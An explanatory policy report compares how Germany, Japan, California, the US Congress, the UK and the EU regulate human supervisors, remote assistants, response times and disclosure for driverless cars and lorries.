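Germany allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes in 2021, on condition that each has a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from a distance. When the vehicle can't continue without breaking its rules, it proposes an alternative, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. If the vehicle makes a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. The law doesn't require anyone to watch the vehicle continuously, and it doesn't specify how many vehicles one person may supervise.

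A 2022 regulation added that technical supervisors must have a background in engineering or a similar technical trade, and a driving licence for the class of vehicle they supervise. An engineer may be better at judging whether a damaged sensor makes a car unsafe. But most requests concern traffic, and engineering training would not have helped the agent in Michigan recognise a school bus.

Since April 2023, Japan's equivalent has been the "specified automated operation supervisor", who rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. If the remote monitoring equipment fails, the supervisor must end the automated trip. After a crash, a remote supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. This last duty addresses the failure in San Francisco better than a rule about remote staff alone, because someone had to go to some of the stranded cars in person.

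SB 1246 became law in California in autumn 2026. Its requirements for remote drivers and local support start in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The March version would have required everyone who advises or controls a commercial driverless vehicle to work in the United States and hold a Californian driving licence. The version the legislature passed requires only remote drivers to be in the country and allows any US licence, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

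Coverage therefore depends on whether remote staff drive the car or only assist it. The June version defined a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who does part of the driving in real time, including braking and steering. Tesla's operators would qualify because they can drive its cars remotely. Waymo's agents in the Philippines probably wouldn't, since they only give advice. Of the seven companies Markey questioned, only Waymo had remote staff abroad, so the rule may not force any of them to move jobs.

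Definitions of remote driving also differ on where the driver can be. Shi and colleagues note that SAE International lets a remote driver sit inside the vehicle, as long as they are not in the driver's seat or using its built-in controls, while a British standard requires them to be outside. California's June wording excluded only the driver's seat. A safety monitor in the passenger seat who can stop the car might count as a remote driver.

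Driverless lorries may get stricter federal rules. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that a House of Representatives committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. The full House had not yet voted on it. The bill would require remote and fallback drivers to be qualified to drive lorries and to work in the United States. It would also require a person on board any lorry carrying hazardous materials that require warning signs.

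The bill would count any time spent monitoring a driverless lorry as driving time. US lorry drivers may drive at most 11 hours before taking ten hours off, and Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. If all their work counted as monitoring, Aurora would have to shorten the shifts or give each person at least an hour of other work. That seems reasonable, given how quickly people's attention fades when they watch a reliable machine.

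Sources disagree about whether the bill would also limit the number of lorries per person. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* reports that the Department of Transportation would have to set a cap. Peters and colleagues say that a committee of companies, unions and safety groups would make recommendations on this, among many other topics. Congress does not choose the number in either account.

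### Required results

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for how safely vehicles drive themselves but leaves staffing largely to the company. The government must write safety principles that make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the trip. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

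Under the Act, a vehicle doesn't count as driving itself if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't call a vehicle self-driving if it makes up for weak software by having someone watch constantly. It can still have staff who answer help requests.

The Act's standard is stricter than the US comparisons with average drivers, but harder to measure, because there is no crash rate for careful drivers alone. So British regulators will have to rely mostly on safety cases and tests, and use crash records as a later check.

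Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. When a system uses faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

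Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The article doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have separate EU safety laws, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it updates those laws.

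The article's weakness is that it contains no test of whether oversight works. Telling people about automation bias seems to do little to prevent it, since some drivers in the Volvo experiments crashed despite being warned. A company could comply on paper by providing a stop button and a training course, even if its supervisors missed most failures. A regulator could require the company to measure what share of failures its supervisors miss, for example by planting faults.

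California's June version of SB 1246 defined the required result more precisely. It required remote staff to be able to respond immediately to all calls. No company could have met that standard, because calls come in at random and there is always some chance that everyone is busy. A usable rule would need a percentage and a time limit, such as 99% of calls within ten seconds, with a separate limit for emergencies.

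An earlier version of the bill required a technician to reach any crash within ten minutes. Industry opponents replied that parts of California have more than 60 miles between motorway exits, citing exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40. California numbers its exits by the mile, so those two are only about 28 miles apart. Driving that far at 70 mph still takes 24 minutes, so the opponents were right that ten minutes was too short. By June, legislators had left it to the state's motor vehicle department to set reasonable response times.

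Under the final law, companies face fines of up to $10,000 if their vehicles block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports the same time limit. The much tougher March version would have fined a company $10,000 for any obstruction during an emergency, and $1,000 for a car that could still drive but blocked a lane for more than five minutes.

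Thirty minutes is a long time to block a fire engine, and the fines are small compared with the cost of staff. At $40 an hour, keeping one more supervisor on duty around the clock costs about $350,000 a year, as much as 35 of the largest fines, so a company deciding purely on cost might accept an occasional fine. The March version also allowed regulators to suspend a company's permit or shrink its fleet after three violations, which would have been a far stronger deterrent.

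Since July 2026, California has required driverless car companies to keep a telephone line open for emergency services whenever their cars are on public roads. Each car must also let nearby responders speak to a remote operator. San Francisco's dispatchers already had a Waymo hotline during the blackout but still waited on hold, so requiring a line does little good without a limit on how long callers wait.

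The truck bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, in a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. The standard's value would depend on whether officials have the time and expertise to challenge what the companies submit.

### What companies must disclose

In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving driverless vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). California also collects data on mileage and long stops. Neither set of rules requires a company to publish how often its vehicles request help or how many supervisors are on duty.

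In a February 2026 letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) described other gaps in the law. It compared remote assistants with airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground and need a federal certificate. Remote assistants have no federal standard, and according to the letter, no federal or state law explicitly required them to be sober at work. The letter also stated that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States, though its source for this was a 2020 paper.

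A published number can mislead if the rules define it narrowly. The letter mentions a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo reported only 21 "disengagements" over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. Markey's office calls the discrepancy unexplained. One likely reason is that California's disengagement reports were meant to record when a test car's automated driving was switched off because of a failure or a danger, so they would omit most remote advice.

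On 31 March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote staff. His office announced at the same time that he was working on a bill to set standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection delay, and for what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Two other bills deal with parts of the problem. The AV Safety Data Act, which Markey had introduced in January, would require companies to report their mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for keeping driverless vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports. Outsiders could use stoppages per mile to compare companies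 and see whether each one was improving, but this measure would leave out the short requests that seem to take up most of an agent's time.

The March version of California's SB 1246 would have gone further. It would have required companies to keep staffing records and to report monthly figures on how often remote or local staff had to take manual control, which the state would have published online. Cortese's summary of the final bill mentions only more reporting on how quickly companies respond to incidents. Those reports will help show whether enough staff were available, but not how much the cars depend on them.

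Germany requires a vehicle's owner to store information that American companies withhold, including how many times and when the technical supervisor approved an alternative manoeuvre. The federal vehicle authority can demand this data and check whether a fleet needs less help as it grows, but the public doesn't see it. Disclosing the figures only to a regulator would answer most of Waymo's objection that competitors could learn from them.

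Britain relies more on punishment. Under the 2024 Act, it can be a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. This gives managers a strong reason to answer a regulator's questions honestly, though the regulator still has to ask the right questions.

Poor data has already affected the debate in California. In its analysis, the Senate committee said the San Francisco blackout stalled "thousands" of Waymo cars, and Cortese's office puts the number at about 1,500. Waymo's filing lists roughly 1,500 long stops but only 829 cars, so both counts are too high, though the delays to ambulances and fire engines were real.

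Congress could still override much of what California has done. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would replace state and local laws on driverless vehicles with national ones, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee was uncertain whether the bill would pass. Two earlier versions, from 2017 and 2021, failed. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that companies would report crashes to a national database and report their total mileage every quarter for at least five years. State agencies could use the database but could not demand the same crash reports from companies.

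National mileage figures would let researchers calculate crash rates for companies that now keep their mileage secret. But if the bill also cancelled California's rules on stops and response times, the public would learn less about how much driverless cars still rely on people.
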